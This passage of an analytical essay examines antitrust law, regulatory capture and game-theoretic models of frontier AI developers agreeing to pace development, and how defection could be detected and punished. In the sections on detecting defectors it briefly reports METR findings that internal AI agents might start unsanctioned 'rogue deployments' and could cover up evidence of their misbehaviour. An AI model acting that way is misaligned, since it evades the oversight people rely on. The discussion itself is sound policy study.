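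Congress was already considering narrower protection. In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which deals with sharing information about the risks of frontier models. A press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) quotes a Google vice-president supporting the act. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers had still not passed the final bill in early December.

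Robert Latta's proposal in the House of Representatives went further. His text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would protect sharing information about AI security risks and also coordinating strategies to reduce those risks through delay. Protecting that coordination comes much closer to permitting a shared limit.

Supporters of an exemption argue that legal uncertainty already makes the public less safe. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that American developers were not working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models' abilities. But Bloomberg had reported in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun cooperating on this, which suggests that the uncertainty did not prevent all cooperation.

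At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley answered proposals for an exemption with "no, no, no" and said he would introduce a bill to make developers pay for the harm that recklessly designed AI agents cause, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. Liability would change companies' incentives to race without any agreement between them, because each would pay for more of the harm from its own accidents. It would work less well for a disaster so large that the company responsible could not pay.

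### Guidance, letters, statutes and mandates

Developers could get legal protection in five main ways:

| Option | Who must act | Protection from private lawsuits | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | None, though courts may find it persuasive | Possibly, but only for their own enforcement |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | None | Only if the department accepts the plan |
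| Existing law on joint research and standards | Nobody, but developers should notify the agencies | Partial | Probably not |
| Narrow waiver | Congress | Yes, within its terms | Depends on the wording |
| Legal mandate | Congress | Yes, for what the law requires | Yes |

The Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In the guidelines, the agencies promised not to challenge certain small collaborations, such as those with no more than 20% of a market, but the leading AI developers would have been too large to benefit. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and Felstead wants these to explain when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies already have a model in their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, where they approved sharing technical information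 about threats. Mondaq warns that this model does not cover talks about release dates or the speed of development.

A business review letter is more specific than guidance. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A letter could settle doubts about an incident-sharing scheme within months. But neither a letter nor guidance can stop a private lawsuit, so an assurance from the administration would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

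The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research and standards bodies limited protection. Courts must judge their work under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies in advance can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. Felstead thinks the Act would cover joint safety tests. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products, so Felstead proposes amending it to cover temporary pauses that respond to specific dangers and can be reviewed by outsiders.

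SAFA might not easily qualify for this protection. The Act covers standards bodies that are open, balance the interests involved, allow appeals and work by consensus. To qualify, a body run by three large developers would have to give their competitors a real voice. The protection also does not extend to the companies that take part in a standards body.

Felstead also considers a waiver modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about threats without breaking antitrust law. Congress could use similar wording to cover information about AI incidents. To allow pacing, Congress would have to say so explicitly, and probably add an expiry date and government supervision.

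A legal mandate is the simplest way to avoid the antitrust problem. If a law required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, the developers would not need to agree on anything. Informal encouragement from the White House does not give them the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The three developers whom the White House told to agree on standards could therefore still break antitrust law, depending on what they agree to.

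### Who profits from the rules?

An agreement can be legal and still benefit the parties to it at the public's expense. Noerr-Pennington protects companies that lobby for a law whether the law is good or bad. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give an industry the power to keep out new competitors, which a private cartel struggles to achieve. Under a licensing law, the state also takes over the enforcement that a private cartel would have to do itself by watching for defectors.

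Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such laws win public support. It describes two groups that favoured bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans. Bootleggers profited because the bans reduced competition from legal sellers. Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm backs many AI companies, applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), casting executives who wanted government protection from new competitors as the bootleggers.

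A company may gain from a rule that costs it money, if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a new audit rule costs every developer $30 million a year, whatever its size. A large developer makes $500 million in profit, and a small one makes $20 million. The small developer can't afford the audits and closes. Its customers move to the large developer, which makes an extra $45 million in profit from them.

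| | Large developer's profit | Small developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $500 million | $20 million |
| Rule for everyone | $515 million | Closes |
| Rule that exempts small developers | $470 million | $20 million |

In this invented example, the large developer gains $15 million from a rule that applies to everyone, even if the audits achieve nothing, but loses $30 million if the rule exempts small companies. A large developer that supports the exemption must therefore see some other benefit, such as a lower risk of disaster or greater public trust.

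Critics made versions of this objection throughout the autumn of 2026. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, objected to large developers writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposed agreement a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. PYMNTS reported that lawmakers and smaller companies feared a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the backlash to a draft AI bill by Anthropic, which leaked in October, put the company on the defensive.

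Open-weight developers can't withdraw a faulty model after release, so a rule requiring withdrawal could hurt them more than audit fees would. If such a rule drove free models off the market, companies that sell access to closed models would lose some of their cheapest competition. Exempting small companies would not solve this problem, because several of the most important open-weight developers, including Meta and Nvidia, are huge.

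### Replies to the capture objection

Size thresholds are the most direct reply to the cartel objection. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would impose its main duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a safety report before each new frontier model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, uses the same revenue figure for its heaviest duties. Anthropic supported that law and is well above the threshold.

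Thresholds don't remove every problem. A growing company's costs may jump when it crosses one. A company with billions from investors but no product could train a dangerous model and still fall below a revenue threshold. A threshold based on computing power would cover that company but would need frequent revision as training becomes more efficient.

A second reply is that mixed motives are weak evidence about whether a rule is good. The bootleggers' profits do not prove the Baptists wrong about alcohol. Opponents of regulation, such as Nvidia and some open-weight developers, also have financial interests, so rejecting arguments on that basis would rule out most of the arguments on both sides.

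The race models offer a better way to separate the motives. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company's own progress raises its profit by more than its rival's progress lowers it. Companies then lose money by slowing down together, unless the danger is real. But suppose the rival's progress has the larger effect, with α = 1 for a company's own progress and β = 2 for its rival's. If both companies advance by 0.1, both profits fall by about 10%. Such companies would want to slow down together even if AI were harmless. Their joint slowdown would work like an ordinary cartel, and customers would get worse products.

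If better models mostly attract new customers and uses, the companies give up profit by slowing down. If better models mostly win customers from competitors, and each generation costs more to train, the companies could profit from agreeing to slow down. To tell which case fits the real market, enforcers judging a pacing agreement would want to see the companies' own forecasts of sales and training costs.

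### What developers paid for

Political spending is a useful check on public statements, because a company that wants regulation only for appearances has little reason to fund candidates who would pass it. Leading the Future, a network of political groups, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It wanted a light national framework instead of differing state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta set up its own political groups in the same period. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

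| Donor | Public position in 2026 | Political spending, August 2025 to February 2026 | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests and waiting periods | For candidates who favour safeguards | Yes |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Limits on how intelligent AI may become | For a group that opposes many state AI laws | Only partly |
| Meta | Each company responsible for its own safety | For candidates friendly to the industry | Yes |

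Brockman gave as an individual, so the donation does not show what OpenAI wanted. It also came more than a year before he and Altman argued for limits. And a supporter of strict national rules could oppose differing state laws without contradiction. Still, an assessment of OpenAI's current position should consider whether its leaders now fund candidates who would enact it.

The totals are hard to reconcile with a simple version of Stigler's theory. If safety laws mainly protected the largest AI companies, those companies and their investors should have spent money supporting them, but most of the early money came from donors who wanted fewer such laws. Anthropic is the exception, and its spending fits both a sincere concern about safety and a hope that regulation will suit its business. However, regulatory capture could also take the form of a weak national law that replaces stricter state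 laws, and spending against state regulation might help bring that about.

### Telling a protective rule from a self-serving one

A rule's form is usually a better guide than its authors' motives to whether it protects the public or shields some companies from competition. A protective rule states a result and lets each company choose how to achieve it. American clean-air law after 1977 instead effectively required new coal plants to install equipment for cleaning their exhaust, even if they burned cleaner coal from the western states, which helped eastern mines that sold dirtier coal. An AI rule that required a particular company's monitoring software would deserve the same suspicion, while one that required developers to show that their models resist misuse would leave open-weight developers a chance to comply.

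A rule is also more credible if it falls most heavily on the companies that proposed it, and if they keep supporting it after lawmakers exempt small competitors. An equal waiting period is less of a sacrifice for the leading company than it appears, because it may preserve that company's advantage.

Standards should set a minimum for safety and never a maximum. The German carmakers' agreement set a maximum, since it stopped each company from doing better than the law required. A limit on capabilities is harder to judge because it necessarily restricts what companies offer. It should at least depend on a specific danger and end when developers can show that they have dealt with that danger, since otherwise it could protect profits indefinitely.

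Finally, companies that will have to obey a rule should have a say in it, and someone other than the people who wrote it should be able to change it. SAFA's reported plan does poorly by this standard because its founders would control the capability threshold that determines which competitors to evaluate. A public regulator could set that threshold instead. So far the strongest candidate for such a rule is the revised outline of the FRONTIER Act. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that it would set a national minimum for safeguards and let states keep laws that are at least as protective. Developers could lobby for it together without a waiver.

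## How would the parties detect a defector?

Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released any of them by 5 November, when METR published a study of the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them by codename as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had had the oldest for at least three months. METR estimated, partly from the unreleased models' scores, that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. As thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

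METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. No agreement limited Anthropic's speed, so this was not defection. But a developer that had signed such an agreement could release models on the agreed schedule while speeding up development internally, and its rivals might not find out for months.

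### How late is too late?

Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their race between two firms. A new model stays hidden inside a firm for a fixed lag *L*. It then becomes public, starts to earn money, and creates risk if it is above the safety threshold. Each firm knows its own progress immediately but learns of its rival's only after the lag. Both start by pacing, and each plans to keep pacing until it sees that the other has sped up, and then to race forever.

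A defector can therefore race for a time *L* before its rival reacts. It keeps the resulting lead of (1 − *g*)*L* because both firms then race at the same speed. Under Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4, pacing is an equilibrium at intermediate levels of risk only if the lag is no longer than a maximum, *L*\*.

With a constant hazard *h* above the threshold, the value of defecting per unit of current profit is

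*B*(*L*) = ∫(0 to *L*) exp[−(*r* − α + β*g* + *h*)*s*] d*s* + exp[β(1 − *g*)*L*] × ∫(*L* to ∞) exp[−(*r* − α + β + *h*)*s*] d*s*.

The first part is the defector's profit while its rival is still pacing. The second is its profit once both are racing, increased by its lasting lead. Pacing forever is worth *P*(0) = 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)].

As before, let α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5, or 0.4. If *x* stands for exp[−(1.5 + *h*)*L*], the value of defecting simplifies to

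*B*(*L*) = (1 − *x*)/(1.5 + *h*) + *x*/(2 + *h*).

The maximum lag is the one that makes this equal to 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, the equation is (1 − *x*)/2.4 + *x*/2.9 = 0.4. This gives *x* = 0.232, so *L*\* = −ln(0.232)/2.4, which is about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, the equation is (1 − *x*)/2.1 + *x*/2.6 = 0.4. Now *x* = 0.832, and *L*\* = −ln(0.832)/2.1, which is only about 0.09. The same method gives the other rows of this table:

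| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing can survive | Defector's lead after that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 or more | Any | – |

Detection must be much faster when the parties see less danger. When the hazard falls by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, the longest tolerable detection lag falls by about 86%. A firm that fears disaster less has less reason of its own to keep pacing, so it does so mainly because its rival would react quickly if it stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms agree on the hazard. If one developer believed it was 0.9 and another 0.6, monitoring would probably have to be fast enough to deter the less worried one.

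The model does not specify how long a unit of time is. If one unit were a year, the two lags would be about seven months and one month. These figures only illustrate the pattern, since firms with a discount rate of 3 a year would be extraordinarily impatient.

The model also assumes that hidden AI models are harmless, but real ones may not be. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. If hidden models are dangerous, secret racing puts everyone at risk before any rival can respond. The defector is also at risk before it earns anything, which should make defection somewhat less attractive.

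### Seven ways to look

The parties could shorten the lag in several ways:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Secrets at risk | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Training and internal models, as work happens | Whatever they lack the time or permission to examine | Most of what a company's own risk team knows | Working at Anthropic since October |
| Audits | Whether controls and safety arguments hold up on a given date | Changes between audits | Internal documents and test results | In use, but slow |
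| Incident reports | Failures that have already happened | A secret training run that goes smoothly | Security flaws | Partly voluntary, with government channels still being set up |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate deception | Work divided among small teams | Anything the person knows | Possible now, but risky for staff |
| Reports of computing use | The size of declared training runs | Undeclared runs and better algorithms | The scale and timing of future models | A US proposal from 2024 |
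| Chip-based checks | What a chip has been doing | Unregistered or altered chips | Few, if the hardware is secure | A proposal, with some components available |
| Inspection of data centres | The number of chips and signs of tampering | What the chips are computing | Location, layout and capacity | Not part of the White House accord |

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators come closest to removing the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh cite METR as an example of a group that could do this. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing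 what they cover, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

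METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A first-tier evaluator could improve a company's safety work, but it may not be free to report a breach, so rivals would have little reason to take its silence as evidence that the company is complying.

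CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, in negotiating the terms, sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews help catch a defector because an employee is unlikely to reveal a secret training run with a manager listening.

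Evaluators' independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR takes donations and isn't paid for its work, although AI companies let it use their models for free. Writing in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision because bank examiners work for the supervisor, not the bank. Sinha adds that David Sacks has complained about METR and Anthropic sharing investors and staff. An agreement among rivals might address this by letting each developer help choose the evaluators who work at the others.

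Six people is also a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. But looking for one large hidden training run would be easier than reviewing everything, because such a run needs many chips and people.

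### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's study of Anthropic's pace is the best test so far of whether outsiders can measure a developer's speed. METR began the study before the embedded evaluators arrived and worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, using data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

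Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that publishing what was driving the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His concern was reasonable, since an agreement to slow down would fail if every member could learn how to speed up from its monitoring.

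Rivals need to know reliably whether a developer has exceeded the limit, but not how it speeds up. Anthropic's redactions went further than keeping its methods secret, because they restricted how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A pacing agreement would therefore have to specify in advance a few figures that no company may redact.

METR's work took 85 days from start to publication, or about 0.23 years. If one unit of time in the model were a year, this would be fast enough to protect pacing at a hazard of 0.8, but not at 0.7. A permanent team should be faster, because it doesn't have to negotiate access and learn the company's systems each time.

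Evaluators who work with several developers also hold confidential information from each of them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see its output, and that everyone at METR refers to the model by a random animal codename, such as "playful-panda". METR's *Updates* record that attackers stole a key to public models in 2026 and later probed the group's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

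### Audits, incidents and informants

An audit is less intrusive than an embedded evaluator but slower. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a staff survey had too small a sample and questions that were not precise enough. So outsiders can find serious weaknesses in a developer's argument. But METR published this review, and its review of the same section in the August report, at least nine weeks after the reports themselves, and a defector would have kept racing in the meantime.

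Outside access has improved since METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that this work took place under non-disclosure agreements and was not an audit. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, so it could not have warned a rival about a breach.

Incident reports help mainly after something has gone wrong. A developer that secretly trained a well-behaved model would have no incident to report, and one that had broken an agreement would be reluctant to report an accident that revealed its model. The reports may also be less reliable because AI systems could cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, as METR warned in October. METR wants companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

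Whistleblowers can expose a breach that a company is hiding. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that the public could trust companies to follow their own policies. A secret race would probably need help from some employees like those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", but a company could divide the work so that few of them knew the whole plan.

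Staff may also be poor judges of how fast their company is progressing. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. People had answered quickly, and faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Whistleblowers are likely to be more reliable about a hidden data centre or a false report than about the pace of progress.

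### Chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes a large number of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. Suppose an agreement capped any training run at 10²⁶ operations, and an inspector found 50,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Running together, they could reach the cap in about 23 days. Inspectors who came every three months could miss a breach, so they would need records of how the chips were used between visits.

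Developers could report their own training runs. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed reporting rules for advanced models and computing clusters. Such reports take few resources to produce, but a defector could leave out a run or split it into several smaller ones.

Chips could also produce the evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that can prove what the chip has done. A developer could use it to prove, without handing over the model, that a training run stayed below a cap. The user would always know what was being proved and could refuse, but refusing would make others suspicious.

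Governments would have to trust the hardware first. They might worry that the country that designed it had built in a backdoor, as some people suspect the NSA of doing with two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the chip down if their outputs differ. International inspectors would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished chips in detail.

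If inspectors examined one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. The chance would be about 10% with 100 compromised chips and 99% with 5,000. Sampling therefore works best against large-scale cheating, such as training a frontier model, and poorly against theft of a finished model, which may require only one compromised chip.

Inspectors would also have to account for older chips without these features and for missing chips, which a government could claim to have lost while secretly using them. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping a register of relevant chips, factories and data centres, and designing chips to stop working unless they receive a valid licence. They think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but existing commercial designs would often not be secure enough. Unlike embedded evaluators, none of these measures is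 ready for an agreement in 2026.

### Counting chips or measuring speed

Sinha compares AI limits with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, because other countries could not detect them from a distance as they could atmospheric tests. The parties secured a useful ban by limiting it to what they could check.

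Amodei has compared a "speed limit" on self-improving AI with SALT, the arms control talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

METR's findings support this objection. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and it estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% came from using AI in the research. Anthropic could therefore have stayed within a limit on the growth of training compute while its progress roughly doubled. Gains from better algorithms and AI research assistants would be hard to detect under such a treaty, as underground tests were under a nuclear test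 ban.

A direct limit on speed would address the right problem, but compliance would be hard to judge. METR estimated Anthropic's current pace at about twice its earlier one, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If an agreement allowed 1.5 times, the same evidence would fit a developer obeying the limit or one moving at double the permitted speed. The index may also exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

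Negotiators could look for something countable that is closely related to speed, such as Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build the next one. Embedded evaluators could check access records to see whether researchers had used the model too early. They would also have to watch for a company that delayed declaring a model finished or used an almost identical earlier version. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable". A cap on computing power could still be worth having if it closed the easiest route to faster progress and the parties didn't mistake it for a cap on progress itself.

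### Could a party leave overnight?

Verification lets the parties detect a breach but doesn't physically prevent one. Aarne and Petrie consider the objection that a state could keep to an agreement for years, then suddenly abandon it and start a dangerous race. Their alternative is to build the agreement's rules into the chips, which would block forbidden training runs. Most or all member states would have to approve any change to the rules. A state that wanted to leave would have to make new chips without the restrictions, which would give the others time to react.

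Aarne and Petrie expect verification alone to be more stable than rules built into chips in most cases. If one side suddenly leaves a verification agreement, the other can quickly do the same, so the first gains only a small lead. With rules built into chips, a state that secretly found a way round them could race ahead while its rivals were stuck with restricted chips. In their simple model of two rival blocs, each side values winning about one and a half times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and whoever defects first has at most a 75% chance of winning. A perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

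Their reply depends on the parties responding to a breach quickly, as well as detecting it quickly. Suppose evaluators need two months to find a breach, the other parties need a month to agree that it happened, and a developer that has been pacing needs another month to return to full speed, for a total lag of four months. If one unit of time is a year, pacing would survive this four-month lag at a hazard of 0.8 but not at 0.7. It would survive the two-month detection lag alone at either hazard.

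Aarne and Petrie allow one exception, for cases where even a brief breach could give a state a decisive advantage or let it do catastrophic damage, because a response would come too late. If verification were nearly immediate, the state would have to do either within perhaps hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. That assumption needs rechecking as models improve, especially if Amodei is right about what a swarm of AI agents could soon do.

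## What makes leaving an agreement costly?

Detecting a defector helps only if the defector then loses more than it gains by leaving. Suppose six developers, A to F, have agreed on a limit. Keeping to the limit costs a developer 3 in lost profit, and each developer that does so makes all six better off by 1 because the shared danger falls. If all six keep to it, each gets 6 − 3, or 3. If one leaves while the other five stay, it gets 5, which is 2 more than if it had stayed. To keep all six in, the agreement has to make a developer that leaves lose more than 2.

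| Mechanism | What a leaver loses | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitments | The restraint of the others | Clauses in developers' safety policies | One exit can set off more |
| Industry enforcement | Membership of the industry's own regulator | FINRA | Weak if firms can do business without joining |
| Market access | Customers or supplies | Montreal Protocol | Members must control something the leaver needs |
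| Consumer law | Freedom from orders and fines | US privacy cases | Can't reach a company that promised nothing |
| Binding safety law | Money, or permission to run a model | State AI laws | Slow to pass and only as strong as its regulator |

### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment is close to a trigger strategy that a company writes down in advance. If F leaves and nobody follows, F gets 5. If three others follow, F gets only 2, less than the 3 it had before, so a developer that expects others to follow in this way will stay.

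The three leading American developers have all put such conditions in their safety policies. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. The clause may not last, because OpenAI was preparing a new version of the policy by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the safety measures might also depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

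Anthropic used to promise adequate safeguards whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, separates what the company plans to do alone from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It then makes two conditional promises to delay:

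- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safeguards and delay until it can.

Neither promise applies until a model is highly capable, which means either that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI research plausibly doubles the rate of progress and seems likely to speed it up further. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before is close to the second threshold. But METR may measure progress differently, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold.

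OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, while Anthropic's second promise requires it to strengthen its own if its rivals are careful. A commitment like Anthropic's reassures rivals more, since a developer that invests in safety and can prove it gets Anthropic to do the same. But the promise applies only if there is strong evidence that *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so a single careless developer is enough to cancel it.

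Conditions like these can also set off a chain of exits. Suppose A will observe the limit if at least one other developer does, B if two do, C if three do, D if four do, and E only if all five others do. F then leaves, perhaps because a new chief executive thinks the danger is small. E follows because only four others remain. D now has only three others, so it leaves too, followed by C, B and A. If E had required only four others, nobody would have followed F, but F would then have kept its 5. Stricter conditions therefore deter defection better, but they also make the agreement collapse more easily.

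One company's retreat from its safety commitments may already have led, slowly, to another's. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their conditions in 2025, and Anthropic followed in 2026. Meta has also backed away from its pledge to pause alone. The research group GovAI worried that others would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI still judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow. The sequence doesn't prove that one retreat caused the next, since all of the companies faced the same competition.

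### How many members are enough?

Under a minimum-participation threshold, an agreement binds nobody until a set number of parties have joined, and it lapses if membership falls below that number. This removes the risk of going first, because a party that signs has no obligations until enough others sign. It also makes each member's decision matter. If the six developers need four members and exactly four join, each gets 1, but a member that left would end the agreement and get nothing.

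| Members needed | Each member gets | Each hold-out gets | Refusals that block the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | – | 1 |

A higher membership threshold produces a better agreement but gives reluctant developers more power. If the agreement needs four members to stay in force, a fifth or sixth can leave without ending it, so membership tends to shrink to four. If it needs all six, nobody can free ride, but one developer that sees no danger can block the agreement.

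The threat to dissolve may not be believable either. If F leaves an agreement that needs six members, the other five would each get 2 by continuing with a threshold of five, and nothing by dissolving it. F might therefore leave, hoping they will renegotiate.

A threshold based on the number of members would also work poorly for AI if the leader creates most of the danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A better threshold would name the frontier developers that must join, or require members to hold a certain share of the computing power used for frontier training. Anthropic's second promise in effect requires every developer to take part. It would be more likely to last if it allowed for a careless developer that was far behind.

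### Expulsion from an industry body

Members of an industry body can also enforce its rules by expelling defectors, but expulsion hurts a firm only if it needs to belong. In 1938, for example, Congress allowed American brokers to regulate themselves through a private association but did not require them to join. The law gave them a reason to join by letting members deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so a broker outside the association had to trade on the same terms as the public. From the 1960s a broker could choose direct supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) instead of joining. In 1983, 45 years after the original law, Congress ended that option and required nearly all firms that trade securities with the public to join.

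The association's successor, FINRA, can now fine, suspend or expel a firm. An expelled firm generally can't keep trading with the public, so a member that dislikes the rules can't gain by leaving.

A private body that can close a business by expelling it needs public oversight. The SEC's oversight gives FINRA much of its authority and also limits that authority. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish FINRA itself. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq market, many of whom were its members. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

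A voluntary AI body such as the planned SAFA could withdraw a developer's membership, but the developer could keep training and selling models and would mainly lose a badge of membership. Losing the badge might matter if customers, insurers or governments required it, as some stock exchanges require audited accounts. Members could not safely create this pressure themselves by refusing to deal with non-members, because a court might treat that as an illegal boycott.

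In 2009, several companies that make synthetic DNA founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary group whose members check customers' identities and compare orders with databases of dangerous organisms. The consortium has said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Screening costs money and delays orders, so firms outside the consortium can undercut its members. Even with membership this high, someone planning an attack needs only one careless supplier.

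Membership doesn't guarantee good screening, either. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them. The US government tried to give suppliers a stronger reason to screen by telling federally funded scientists to buy only from those that did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy, which shows that a club relying on a government's buying power can lose that support when the government changes its policy.

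### Shutting hold-outs out of the market

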